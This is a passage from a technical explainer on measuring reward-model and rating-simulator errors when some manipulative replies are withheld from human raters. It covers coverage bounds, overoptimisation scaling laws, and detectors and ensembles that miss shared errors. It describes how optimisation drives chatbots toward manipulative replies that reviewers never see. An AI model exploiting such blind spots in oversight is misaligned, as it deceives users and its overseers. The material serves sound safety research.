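The correction requires the probability of a human check to be known and greater than zero for every input. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses the same form of estimate with the same condition. The requirement that every kind of input have some chance of a human rating is *coverage*, which statisticians also call positivity or overlap. Egami and colleagues note that most social scientists can easily meet the condition because they have the whole collection of documents and choose which to read.

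Very small probabilities meet the condition but can still give poor estimates. If the company checked withheld replies at a rate of 0.1%, and the simulator were wrong on half of them, it would have about a 37% chance of finding none of those errors. Otherwise, it would count each error it found as 1,000. Any single estimate would therefore be nearly useless, even though the estimates would be right on average.

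Koomullil (2026) faced this problem in *Counting Under Disagreement*, which estimates how much private money US universities receive for research. Language models labelled 121,070 grant descriptions, and people read a sample of 651. Koomullil then used the sample to test rules for choosing which descriptions people should read. One rule favoured large grants that the models were likely to have mislabelled. It made the estimate more precise, but its confidence intervals missed the true value too often when some descriptions had almost no chance of being selected. Giving every description a minimum chance of selection improved the intervals. A company that wants to spare its raters can therefore have them check withheld replies less often than other replies, but its estimates will be less precise.

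### When the probability is zero

If the company refuses to show any withheld replies, p is zero for each of them. They never enter the sum, so the estimate counts them as if the simulator had made no mistakes on them. In Egami and colleagues' formula, c is always 0 for these replies, so the simulator's predictions go uncorrected on the replies where nobody has tested it.

In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove a general version of this for systems, such as recommenders, that learn from records of their past actions. The expected error of the inverse-probability estimate is minus the reward the system would have earned from actions that never appear in the records. Adding more records of the other actions doesn't reduce this error.

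The missing actions can also make a bad system look good. In one example, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. If at least 60% of the bad policy's actions never appear in the records, its missing penalties count as zero, and training may select it over the good policy even with unlimited data. For the same reason, a chatbot whose replies are mostly withheld could look excellent if the company estimates its average penalty from permitted replies alone.

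Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to handle untried actions: forbidding them, extrapolating their rewards, and allowing only policies that rarely choose them. They found the third particularly effective. It limits the damage from untried actions but doesn't show what their rewards would have been.

The company can still put limits on the simulator's error rate in its random sample. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 replies and the company refuses to show people 20 of them. Checks of the other 980 find 49 errors. The error rate for the whole sample is then between 4.9%, if the simulator was right on all 20, and 6.9% (69 errors), if it was wrong on all 20. The company can't narrow that range without an assumption about those 20 replies.

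The simulator's error rate rises from 3% in tier 0 to 15% in tier 2, so its average of 5% on permitted replies (49 errors out of 980) may not apply to withheld ones.

In general, if s is the share of replies that raters never see and e is the error rate on the rest,

lowest possible total error = (1 − s) × e
highest possible total error = (1 − s) × e + s

These are worst-case bounds, a method associated with the economist Charles Manski. They are always s apart, so checking more permitted replies can't narrow the gap. A gap of two percentage points may be tolerable, but training tends to push a chatbot towards replies that its reward model overrates, and some of those may be in the withheld region. If 30% of replies end up there and the error rate elsewhere stays at 5%, the lower bound is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% and the upper bound is 3.5% + 30% = 33.5%. The lower bound falls because fewer replies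 are in the region where the company can find errors.

### The same problem in lending and bail

Banks and courts have dealt with missing outcomes for much longer. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved. The range of possible results depends on how common these unrecorded cases are, just as the range for the company that withholds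 replies depends on how many it withholds.

A lender can pay to learn how applicants it would normally refuse would repay, by approving some applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a lender in Spain that approved 1,967 applications this way, including some it would normally have refused. The random approvals play roughly the same role as Christiano's coin. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved normally. The second group alone would be an unrealistically easy population for testing a scoring model.

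But refusals can't explain that whole gap. The lender had turned down 18,047 other applicants. Even if all of them would have fallen behind, the rate among accepted and refused applicants together would have been 58%, still below 66%. The randomly approved group must have differed in some other way, perhaps in when they applied. Worst-case bounds apply only to the population that produced the data, so the company couldn't rely on its bounds for next year's chatbot either.

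Courts can't always get coverage in this way. Judges differ in how readily they release people, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses those differences to compare a model with the judges, since outcomes can be observed for defendants whom lenient judges release but strict ones would detain. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that some defendants have no chance of release. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. A model has to extrapolate to such defendants from other people's outcomes.

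They suggest using the experts' agreement as evidence. If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, the method counts those defendants as cases where release would have gone badly. They tested this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, using partly artificial labels constructed so that confident experts were right. A model trained only on observed outcomes performed poorly on the cases the experts had confidently screened out, and tests on observed outcomes alone didn't reveal this problem.

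The company could borrow this idea for considered judgments. If the experts who classify a message all agree that it is too manipulative to show, they probably also agree that an informed reader would reject it. Doing the same for reactions would be a mistake, because the experts withhold the message when they expect it to work on people. Their agreement therefore suggests that readers would approve of it.

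Another approach is to assume a limit on how much the unseen cases differ from the seen ones, then calculate the range of possible error. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops this approach. Suppose the company assumes that the simulator's error rate on withheld replies is between the 15% it found in tier 2 and three times that, or 45%. With 2% of replies withheld, total error is then between 5.2% and 5.8%. With 30% withheld, it is between 8% and 17%.

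Those ranges are much more useful than the worst-case ones, but they depend on the factor of three, which the company made up. The lending case offers a better basis for such a guess. Rambachan and colleagues assume that every kind of applicant has at least some chance of a loan, so a refused applicant can be compared with accepted ones whose records look the same. But loan officers may have noticed something that isn't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gets a single answer instead of a range only by assuming that no such hidden factor matters and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

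The company, by contrast, knows exactly why each rating is missing, because it wrote the rule. But knowing the rule doesn't help, because no permitted reply has the same severity as a withheld one.

### How many viewings are needed

Suppose the company does show raters the 20 withheld replies in its sample, and the simulator predicts every rating correctly. If its true error rate on withheld replies is w, the probability of 20 correct predictions is (1 − w)^20. This falls to 5% when w is about 14%, so the company can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 14%.

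Bringing the limit down to 1% requires 299 viewings without an error, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 5%. Dividing three by the number of error-free viewings gives the approximate limit, so 20 viewings give about 15% and 300 give about 1%.

A single mistake changes the calculation, and with a few mistakes the estimated error rate is rather imprecise. If the simulator gets 3 of the 20 wrong, the best estimate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%.

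Twenty viewings can still do a lot for the total error rate, especially when many replies are withheld:

| Share withheld | Withheld replies viewed | Lowest total error | Highest total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 2% | 20, no errors | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 30% | none | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| 30% | 20, no errors | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The upper limits in the rows with viewings hold at 95% confidence. When 30% of replies are withheld, viewing 20 of them and finding no errors shrinks the range from 30 percentage points to about four. The first few viewings narrow the range by far the most, which matters to anyone deciding whether viewings are acceptable. If showing the material to raters is illegal, no viewings are possible and the full range remains.

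A fixed checking rate also exposes more people as a chatbot gets worse. At a 1% rate, the company would show raters about 20 withheld replies when 2% of replies are withheld, but about 300 when 30% are. It could cap the number at 20 and accept a weaker limit on the error rate. Having several people rate each reply would multiply the exposures.

The 20 replies must be drawn at random from all the withheld replies the chatbot writes now, not from those it wrote before further training. If the company picks the 20 mildest to protect its raters, the 14% limit applies only to replies that mild, and the more severe ones still have no chance of being checked.

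## How reward models fail beyond the ratings they were trained on

For replies that raters never see, the company relies on the simulator to extrapolate from the kinds of replies they did rate. Noise and too little data can also cause wrong predictions, but those problems are easier to fix. Noise is random variation in the ratings, and it averages out as ratings accumulate. If some kind of reply has only a few ratings, the company can collect more. Neither remedy corrects extrapolation errors, because even a million careful ratings of tiers 0, 1 and 2 include none from the withheld tiers.

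### Two models that agree on every permitted reply

Suppose a reward model's score depends only on a reply's severity tier, s. Model A gives a score of 6 − s. Model B gives

6 − s + k × max(0, s − 2)

where max(0, s − 2) is zero up to tier 2 and then grows by 1 with each tier. The two models agree on everything the company can show to raters:

| Tier | Model A | Model B, k = 5 | Model B, k = 100 |
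|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 (withheld) | 3 | 8 | 103 |
| 4 (withheld) | 2 | 12 | 202 |

The models can disagree about tier 3 by any amount, because k can be any number and no permitted rating helps to determine it. Model B isn't especially unusual, since many neural networks are built from functions like max(0, x). If the simulator predicted ratings from 1 to 10, the models could disagree by at most nine points, but that is the full range of the scale.

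Training might favour the simpler Model A, but the simpler model isn't always right. Readers may mark down mild manipulation because they notice it and approve of severe manipulation because it works on them. Their reactions would then worsen up to tier 2 and improve after it, as in Model B with k = 5. Model A's steady decline is more plausible for their considered judgments.

The same ambiguity arises when two features of a text always occur together in training. Suppose every correct reply in the ratings sounds confident, every wrong one sounds hesitant, and raters prefer the correct ones by 2 points. A reward model can attribute the whole difference to correctness or to tone and fit the ratings equally well. If a manipulative reply is confident but wrong, a model that learned correctness will score it like any other wrong reply, while a model that learned tone will score it as highly as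 the correct ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain that if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They had seen this happen in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length.

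### How optimisation finds the errors

A simulator's errors on a rare kind of reply hardly matter if the developer picks replies at random. They matter much more under optimisation pressure, the push towards outputs that the simulator scores highly. The simplest way to apply this pressure is best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n replies to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

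Suppose the simulator overrates one in 20 of the withheld replies so badly that they score above every permitted reply. That is 100 of the company's 100,000 replies, so these mistakes add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error rate. If every prompt has the same 0.1% share of such replies, the probability that one of them wins is 1 − 0.999^n:

| Replies per prompt (n) | Chance that an overrated reply wins |
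|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible policy under this penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1 and the overrated replies score 7 points above all the others, their share rises from 0.1% to about 52%. *CriticHack* (2026) uses this formula to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify for a robot, and finds that evaluation of a visual reward model masked failures on exactly those outcomes.

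Some errors do not get worse in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model still ranks replies correctly if it adds the same constant to every score, so selecting by its scores does no harm.

Purely random errors are also fairly mild. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both follow normal distributions, and both average zero. Gao and colleagues give the expected true quality of a reply with a given score:

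expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a reply with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. A higher score still means better quality on average, so if quality falls as scores rise, there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extrapolation, in which the link between score and quality weakens as optimisation moves the chatbot's replies away from those in the training data.

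Human review has a similar selection effect. If half of 100 flawed outputs have an obvious flaw that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half have a subtle flaw that they catch 10% of the time, then 5 obvious and 45 subtle flaws remain after review. The subtle flaws have risen from 50% to 90% of the errors. Training on the reviewers' approval then makes outputs like the remaining ones more common. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when AI agents carry out safety research and people judge the results, optimisation will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They have not measured this effect. Withholding replies is the extreme case, since raters catch none of the errors in replies they never see.

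### A larger model in place of people

Measuring these effects with people would take an enormous number of ratings. In their 2022 experiments at OpenAI, Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model instead:

1. A language model wrote pairs of replies to a wide range of prompts.
2. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters scored both replies, and the higher score counted as the preference. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers set aside 10% for testing.
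3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons.
4. They optimised a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked its gold score.

The gold score stood for what people really want, and the proxy score was all that the optimisation could use.

They measured how far the language model had moved from the starting model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text the optimised model writes, one divides the probability of that text under the optimised model by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 4 for n = 148 and 10 for n = 60,000.

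Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are constants that the researchers fit to each set-up. Roughly, α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly the gain wears off. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength above. The starting model's average gold score is 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average.

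With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives a gold score of 0.83 for n = 10, a peak of 1.00 for n = 148, and 0.66 for n = 60,000. The last 59,852 candidates therefore reduce the gain by about a third, but the proxy score would rise throughout, so a developer who saw only the proxy would believe they had helped. In general, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the output is no better than the starting model's.

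In the reinforcement-learning formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at a distance of about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so gold scores fell less under optimisation against them. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence stopped the optimisation earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

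Later experiments found the same rise and fall with other training methods and rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a written list of criteria. On medical questions outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

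Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to test how much additional comparisons help. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, as they did, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the preference labels.

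They also analyse a simplified mathematical model in which the quality of each response is independent of all the others. In this model, comparisons provide no information about a response that never appears in one, so the best estimate of its quality is the average. Real reward models do better when unrated responses resemble rated ones, but a developer who relies on this resemblance assumes that it also holds for the withheld responses.

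### What the larger model cannot show

With a gold model, researchers can score any text as often as they like without harming anyone. Its score is correct by definition, so they know the proxy's error exactly, even on outputs far from the training data. The experiments therefore show that a reward model can look accurate on ordinary replies and still lead optimisation towards worse outputs.

Gao and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish how large overoptimisation would be if people replaced the gold reward model. Their set-up leaves out the gap between preference labels and what people actually want, which they list as a separate source of overoptimisation. They also caution that the reward models may resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy make the same mistake, the experiment counts it as a success.

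The problem is worse for withheld inputs. If the gold model learned from ratings of ordinary replies, its score for a severely manipulative message is also an extrapolation. Reading such a message might also change a person's beliefs or leave them less able to judge the next one, but scoring it has no such effect on the gold model. Suppose the company ran all 2,000 withheld replies through a gold model and found that its simulator disagreed on 12% of them. That figure would measure disagreement between two models, and the simulator's error rate against human reactions could be far higher or lower.

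The language models in the 2022 experiments were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

They also calculate how much fresh ratings could help. If the developer splits reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new ratings at each stage, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same, that the distances add up, and that people rate what the chatbot writes at each stage. If the chatbot has started to write withheld replies, the new ratings leave out the replies for which they are most needed.

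### Low training error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with very low error on its training data does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the difference between the value of the best available policy and the value of the policy that training produces.

A reward model can have a low average error on its training data and still cause high regret when a chatbot maximises its score. Suppose an honest reply has a true value of 0.8, a lazy one 0.3 and a manipulative one 0, and manipulative replies make up 0.1% of the training data. The reward model scores the honest and lazy replies correctly but gives the manipulative ones a score of 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.001 × (1 − 0)² = 0.001. A chatbot that maximises the score writes only manipulative replies, so the regret is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If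 manipulative replies made up only 0.01% of the data, the error would be ten times smaller and the regret would still be 0.8.

This failure occurs only when the overrated replies are rare in the training data and optimisation is strong enough to make them common.

If every kind of reply makes up at least a share q of the data, the reward model's error on any one kind is at most √(mean squared error / q). With a mean squared error of 0.001 and q = 10%, that limit is 0.1. The model can then overrate the reply it chooses by at most 0.1 and underrate the best reply by at most 0.1, so regret (how much worse the chosen reply is than the best one) is at most 0.2. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also relies on coverage to turn a limit on prediction error into a limit on regret. For replies that nobody has rated, q is zero and there is no such limit.

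The other condition offers some reassurance if training is brief. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified chatbot that answers a single prompt. They prove that errors on replies the chatbot is initially very unlikely to write have a negligible effect on training up to a given time. However, the highest initial probability the proof covers shrinks exponentially with training time. In one version of their set-up, each extra unit of time divides it by e^10, or about 22,000, so the company's 2% of withheld replies would soon be far above the limit.

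Shang and colleagues also show that the direction of an error matters. If the reward model scores a bad reply too low, training generally moves away from it anyway. Underrating a mediocre reply can even help, because training can otherwise get stuck on common, fairly good replies when better ones are rare. For the company's training run, then, the dangerous mistake is overrating withheld replies. Underrating them still matters to the company's safety team, which uses the simulator's predictions to measure danger.

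### Giving some ratings more weight

As a chatbot changes during training, its replies become less like the ones people rated. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct for this without collecting new ratings. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons between replies from the starting chatbot.
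2. Train the chatbot against this reward model for a while.
3. For each pair of rated replies, calculate how much likelier the current chatbot is to write them than the starting chatbot was.
4. Train the reward model again on the same comparisons, multiplying each one's training penalty by that ratio.
5. Continue training the chatbot against the new reward model, and repeat.

If the current chatbot is twice as likely as the earlier version to write reply A and three times as likely to write reply B, the comparison between them gets a weight of 2 × 3 = 6. This is *importance weighting*, which is closely related to the inverse-probability estimate for random checks. It helps when a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, because it makes the model most accurate on what the chatbot writes now, rather than on what it used to write, as ordinary training does. Ackermann and colleagues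 show that, without the weights, training may fail to produce the best chatbot even with unlimited ratings.

Tests of the method used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. For a small model that summarised online posts, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% with three rounds of the method. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, it rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5%.

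It is doubtful how much of this improvement comes from the weights. Raw weights vary so much that they make training unstable, so in the language-model experiments Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. That turns a weight of a million into about 1.014, so nearly every comparison counts the same. They also changed the KL penalty to keep the chatbot close to its most recent version rather than the original. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The clearest evidence for the weights comes from a two-dimensional toy problem, where the researchers used them at full strength and got close to the best possible policy in three rounds.

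Even at full strength, the weights can only redistribute ratings that exist. Suppose that after further training, 30% of what the company's chatbot writes falls in the withheld tiers:

| Replies | Share of rated replies | Share of replies now | Weight | Simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | 71.4% | 40% | 0.56 | 3% |
| Tier 1 | 20.4% | 20% | 0.98 | 8% |
| Tier 2 | 8.2% | 10% | 1.23 | 15% |
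| Withheld | 0% | 30% | 30% / 0 | unknown |

The company can use the weights to estimate the simulator's error rate on permitted replies. If the error rate within each tier stays the same, the overall rate on these replies has risen from 5% to (0.40 × 3% + 0.20 × 8% + 0.10 × 15%) / 0.70, or about 6.1%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this kind of difference between training replies and optimised replies a reward-model generalization gap. The company can't make the same estimate for the withheld replies, because their weight would be 30% divided by zero and there are no ratings to multiply by it.

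Ackermann and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that the starting chatbot have some chance of writing anything the current one might write. They note that language models always meet this condition, because they give every possible text a probability above zero. In their set-up people rate whatever the starting chatbot writes, so any text it could write could also be rated. That is no longer true when the company removes severe replies before the raters see them.

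### Bounds with a reward-shift term

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how far a chatbot's measured performance can be from its true performance. It is the sum of three terms. One covers the finite sample of prompts and replies used for the measurement, and another covers a common shortcut, clipping, in how developers calculate the KL penalty. The remaining term covers reward shift, the change from the replies that trained the reward model to the replies the chatbot writes now:

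reward-shift error ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training replies)

To calculate C, one divides the current probability of each reply by its probability in the training data, squares this ratio, averages the squares over the training data and takes the square root. If the chatbot hasn't changed, C is 1. C grows quickly when the chatbot starts to favour replies that were rare in the training data.

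In the example with the honest, lazy and manipulative replies, this limit is exact. The chatbot ends up writing only the kind of reply that made up 0.1% of the training data, so C is √(1/0.001), or about 31.6. The square root of the mean squared error is √0.001, or about 0.0316. Their product is 1, which is the difference between the score of 1 and the true value of 0.

Now suppose the company had obtained ratings for withheld replies in proportion to their 2% share, and the chatbot later wrote them 30% of the time. If the mix within the permitted and withheld groups stayed the same, then

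C = √(0.30² / 0.02 + 0.70² / 0.98) = √5 ≈ 2.2

If the root mean squared error were 0.1, the reward-shift error would be at most 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. If withheld replies had made up only 0.1% of the rated data, C would be about 9.5 and the limit would be 0.95, which is nearly useless. Measuring the chatbot on more prompts wouldn't lower either limit, because it shrinks only the sampling term. Tang and colleagues suggest collecting preference data closer to what the chatbot now writes, but the company has ruled that out. They also note that developers who collect only comparisons usually can't observe the mean squared error directly.

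If the ratings include no withheld replies at all, the calculation divides by zero and C is infinite, even for a chatbot that writes only one such reply in a million. Tang and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. The actual error is finite, because rewards run from 0 to 1 and one reply in a million can shift their average by at most a millionth. If withheld replies made up 30% of the chatbot's output, they could shift the average by up to 0.30, the same gap as in the worst-case bounds.

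## Detecting inputs unlike those that were tested

The company has no ratings of its 2,000 withheld replies, but software can analyse the replies without anyone reading them. A *shift detector* flags inputs unlike those that developers used to train or test a simulator. Such a warning is useful because many reward models, especially those that output only a number, become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of reasoning tasks.

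People use shift detectors to answer three different questions:

- Is the input unusual? The answer depends on the input and on the data the developers used.
- Is the simulator unsure? The answer depends on the simulator as well.
- Is the simulator wrong? The answer depends on what a person would say.

A simulator can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about one that looks ordinary. Suppose a user asks how to cancel a subscription, and the chatbot gives the correct steps as a poem in the style of *Beowulf*. The simulator has never been given anything like it, but correctly predicts that readers would approve. Another reply uses the same friendly prose as thousands of permitted replies, but plays on the user's fear of losing family photos that cancelling wouldn't delete. The simulator confidently predicts approval again. Informed readers would disapprove, so this prediction is wrong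 if the company wants considered judgments.

### Distance from familiar replies

A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and similar texts usually get similar numbers. A detector can therefore measure how far a new reply's numbers are from those of familiar replies.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each number normally varies. If s is the new reply's representation, μ the average representation of familiar replies and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

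d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

When the numbers vary independently, d² is the sum of their squared distances from average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a representation has two such numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Reply A is 4 units above average on the first number, which is two standard deviations, so d² = 4. Reply B is 2 units above average on the second, which is four standard deviations, so d² = 16. B is more unusual, although A is further from average in the original units.

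If familiar replies follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that a familiar reply would lie at a distance of d or more. When two numbers describe each reply, this probability (the p-value) is e^(−d²/2), or 13.5% for A and 0.03% for B. A detector with a threshold of 1% flags only B.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a detector of this kind into a reward model called InfoRM:

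1. They train the reward model to compress each reply into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. Training penalises the model for keeping information that doesn't help predict which reply raters prefer.
2. They run replies from the chatbot as it was before reinforcement learning through the model, and calculate μ and Σ.
3. They calculate d² for each reply that the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning.
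4. They convert d² into a p-value and flag the reply if this is below a threshold such as 0.01.
5. They track the share of replies flagged, as a measure of how badly the chatbot is exploiting the reward model.

They tested this on four chatbots with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a reply as exploitation if it was very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. The labelled replies consistently lay far from the familiar ones, while the chatbots' other replies stayed close. When a chatbot trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of its replies that were flagged started low and then rose sharply. Using that share to decide when to stop training produced a chatbot that GPT-4 judged to be better.

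Miao and colleagues also tried subtracting a distance penalty from the reward. On prompts about harmful topics, a Llama 2 chatbot trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained with InfoRM alone, lost 16.3% and tied the rest. On ordinary requests for help, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

The result depends heavily on the representation. In an ordinary reward model, the outliers did not reliably correspond to exploitation, so a developer can't simply add this test to an existing simulator. Within InfoRM, plain distance and the angle between representations failed to separate the groups that Mahalanobis distance separated. Despite its 1% threshold, the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary replies, because Miao and colleagues drop the most outlying familiar replies to make the rest fit a normal distribution better.

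The company can check how useful the flags are, at least on permitted replies. If the detector flags 1% of them, or 980 replies, people can rate them all. Suppose the simulator is wrong on 20% of these, or 196. The other 97,020 permitted replies then contain the remaining 4,704 errors, an error rate of 4.8%. The simulator is about four times as likely to be wrong on a flagged reply, so the flags are informative, but 96% of the errors are in replies that the detector didn't flag.

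### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can also train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values, and see where their scores differ. The models should agree where the ratings determine the answer, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere, as Models A and B do in tier 3. An ensemble would reveal this difference only if it contained both kinds of model, rather than five copies of Model A.

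The usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the members' scores. This can overstate disagreement, because two members that score a reply at 1.5 and 101.5 have a standard deviation of about 71 but may predict the same preferences. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, adds a training penalty that keeps every member's scores centred on zero.

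Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in their final training, but even their members shared errors.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and an independent part of its own. For J members,

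variance of the average score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own) / J
expected disagreement = Var(own) × (J − 1) / J

The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. If four members have a shared error with a standard deviation of 2 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, their scores typically differ by about 0.17, but their average is typically off by about 2. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the scores typically differ by about 1.7, roughly ten times as much, but the average is typically off by about 1, roughly half as much.

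They also prove that no other analysis of the scores can reveal a shared error without an outside check or a further assumption. For example, all four members would give a manipulative reply an 8 whether its quality was 8 and their shared error 0, or its quality was 2 and their shared error 6.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than two. Afrin and Shihab measured these errors against another model, and noise in that model looks like an error all four judges share, so the four could be worth more than 1.5 independent judges. They could also be worth less, if the other model made the same mistakes they did.

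In another experiment, five judges scored a small language model's answers to school mathematics problems that had an exact answer key. Each problem had up to 32 answers. The answer with the highest average score was correct for 10% of the 120 test problems, although at least one answer was correct for 36.7%. Averaging all five judges' scores improved on a single judge by 2.8 percentage points and made the scores less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

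Most chatbot replies have no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two models whose scores could each stand in for true quality, and found that the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A company that used one of these models as its outside check on open-ended replies could reach a very different verdict with the other.

### Uncertainty within a single model

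A Bayesian method calculates how much a prediction would vary across all the settings of a model that fit the ratings reasonably well. In the simplest version in *RewardUQ*, the score is a weighted sum of a reply's features, z, and the uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

H is the sum of the squared differences in features between the two replies in every training comparison, plus a constant, λ. Suppose λ is 1 and the features vary independently. If 99 comparisons have replies that differ by 1 in politeness, H for politeness is 100, and a reply with a politeness of 1 has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. For a feature that never differed within a comparison, H is 1, and a reply with a value of 1 on that feature has an uncertainty of 1.

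The value of u does not depend on which replies the raters chose. It mostly measures how unusual the reply is, although it is presented as the model's uncertainty. Other versions give more weight to comparisons that the model scores as close, so they depend indirectly on the ratings.

*RewardUQ* compared this Bayesian method with two kinds of ensemble and with dropout, which disables random parts of a model and measures how much its output changes. The base models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets had between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The Bayesian method did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one training set. The size and prior training of the base model mattered more than the choice of method, and larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more overconfident. All the tests used an ordinary benchmark for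 reward models.

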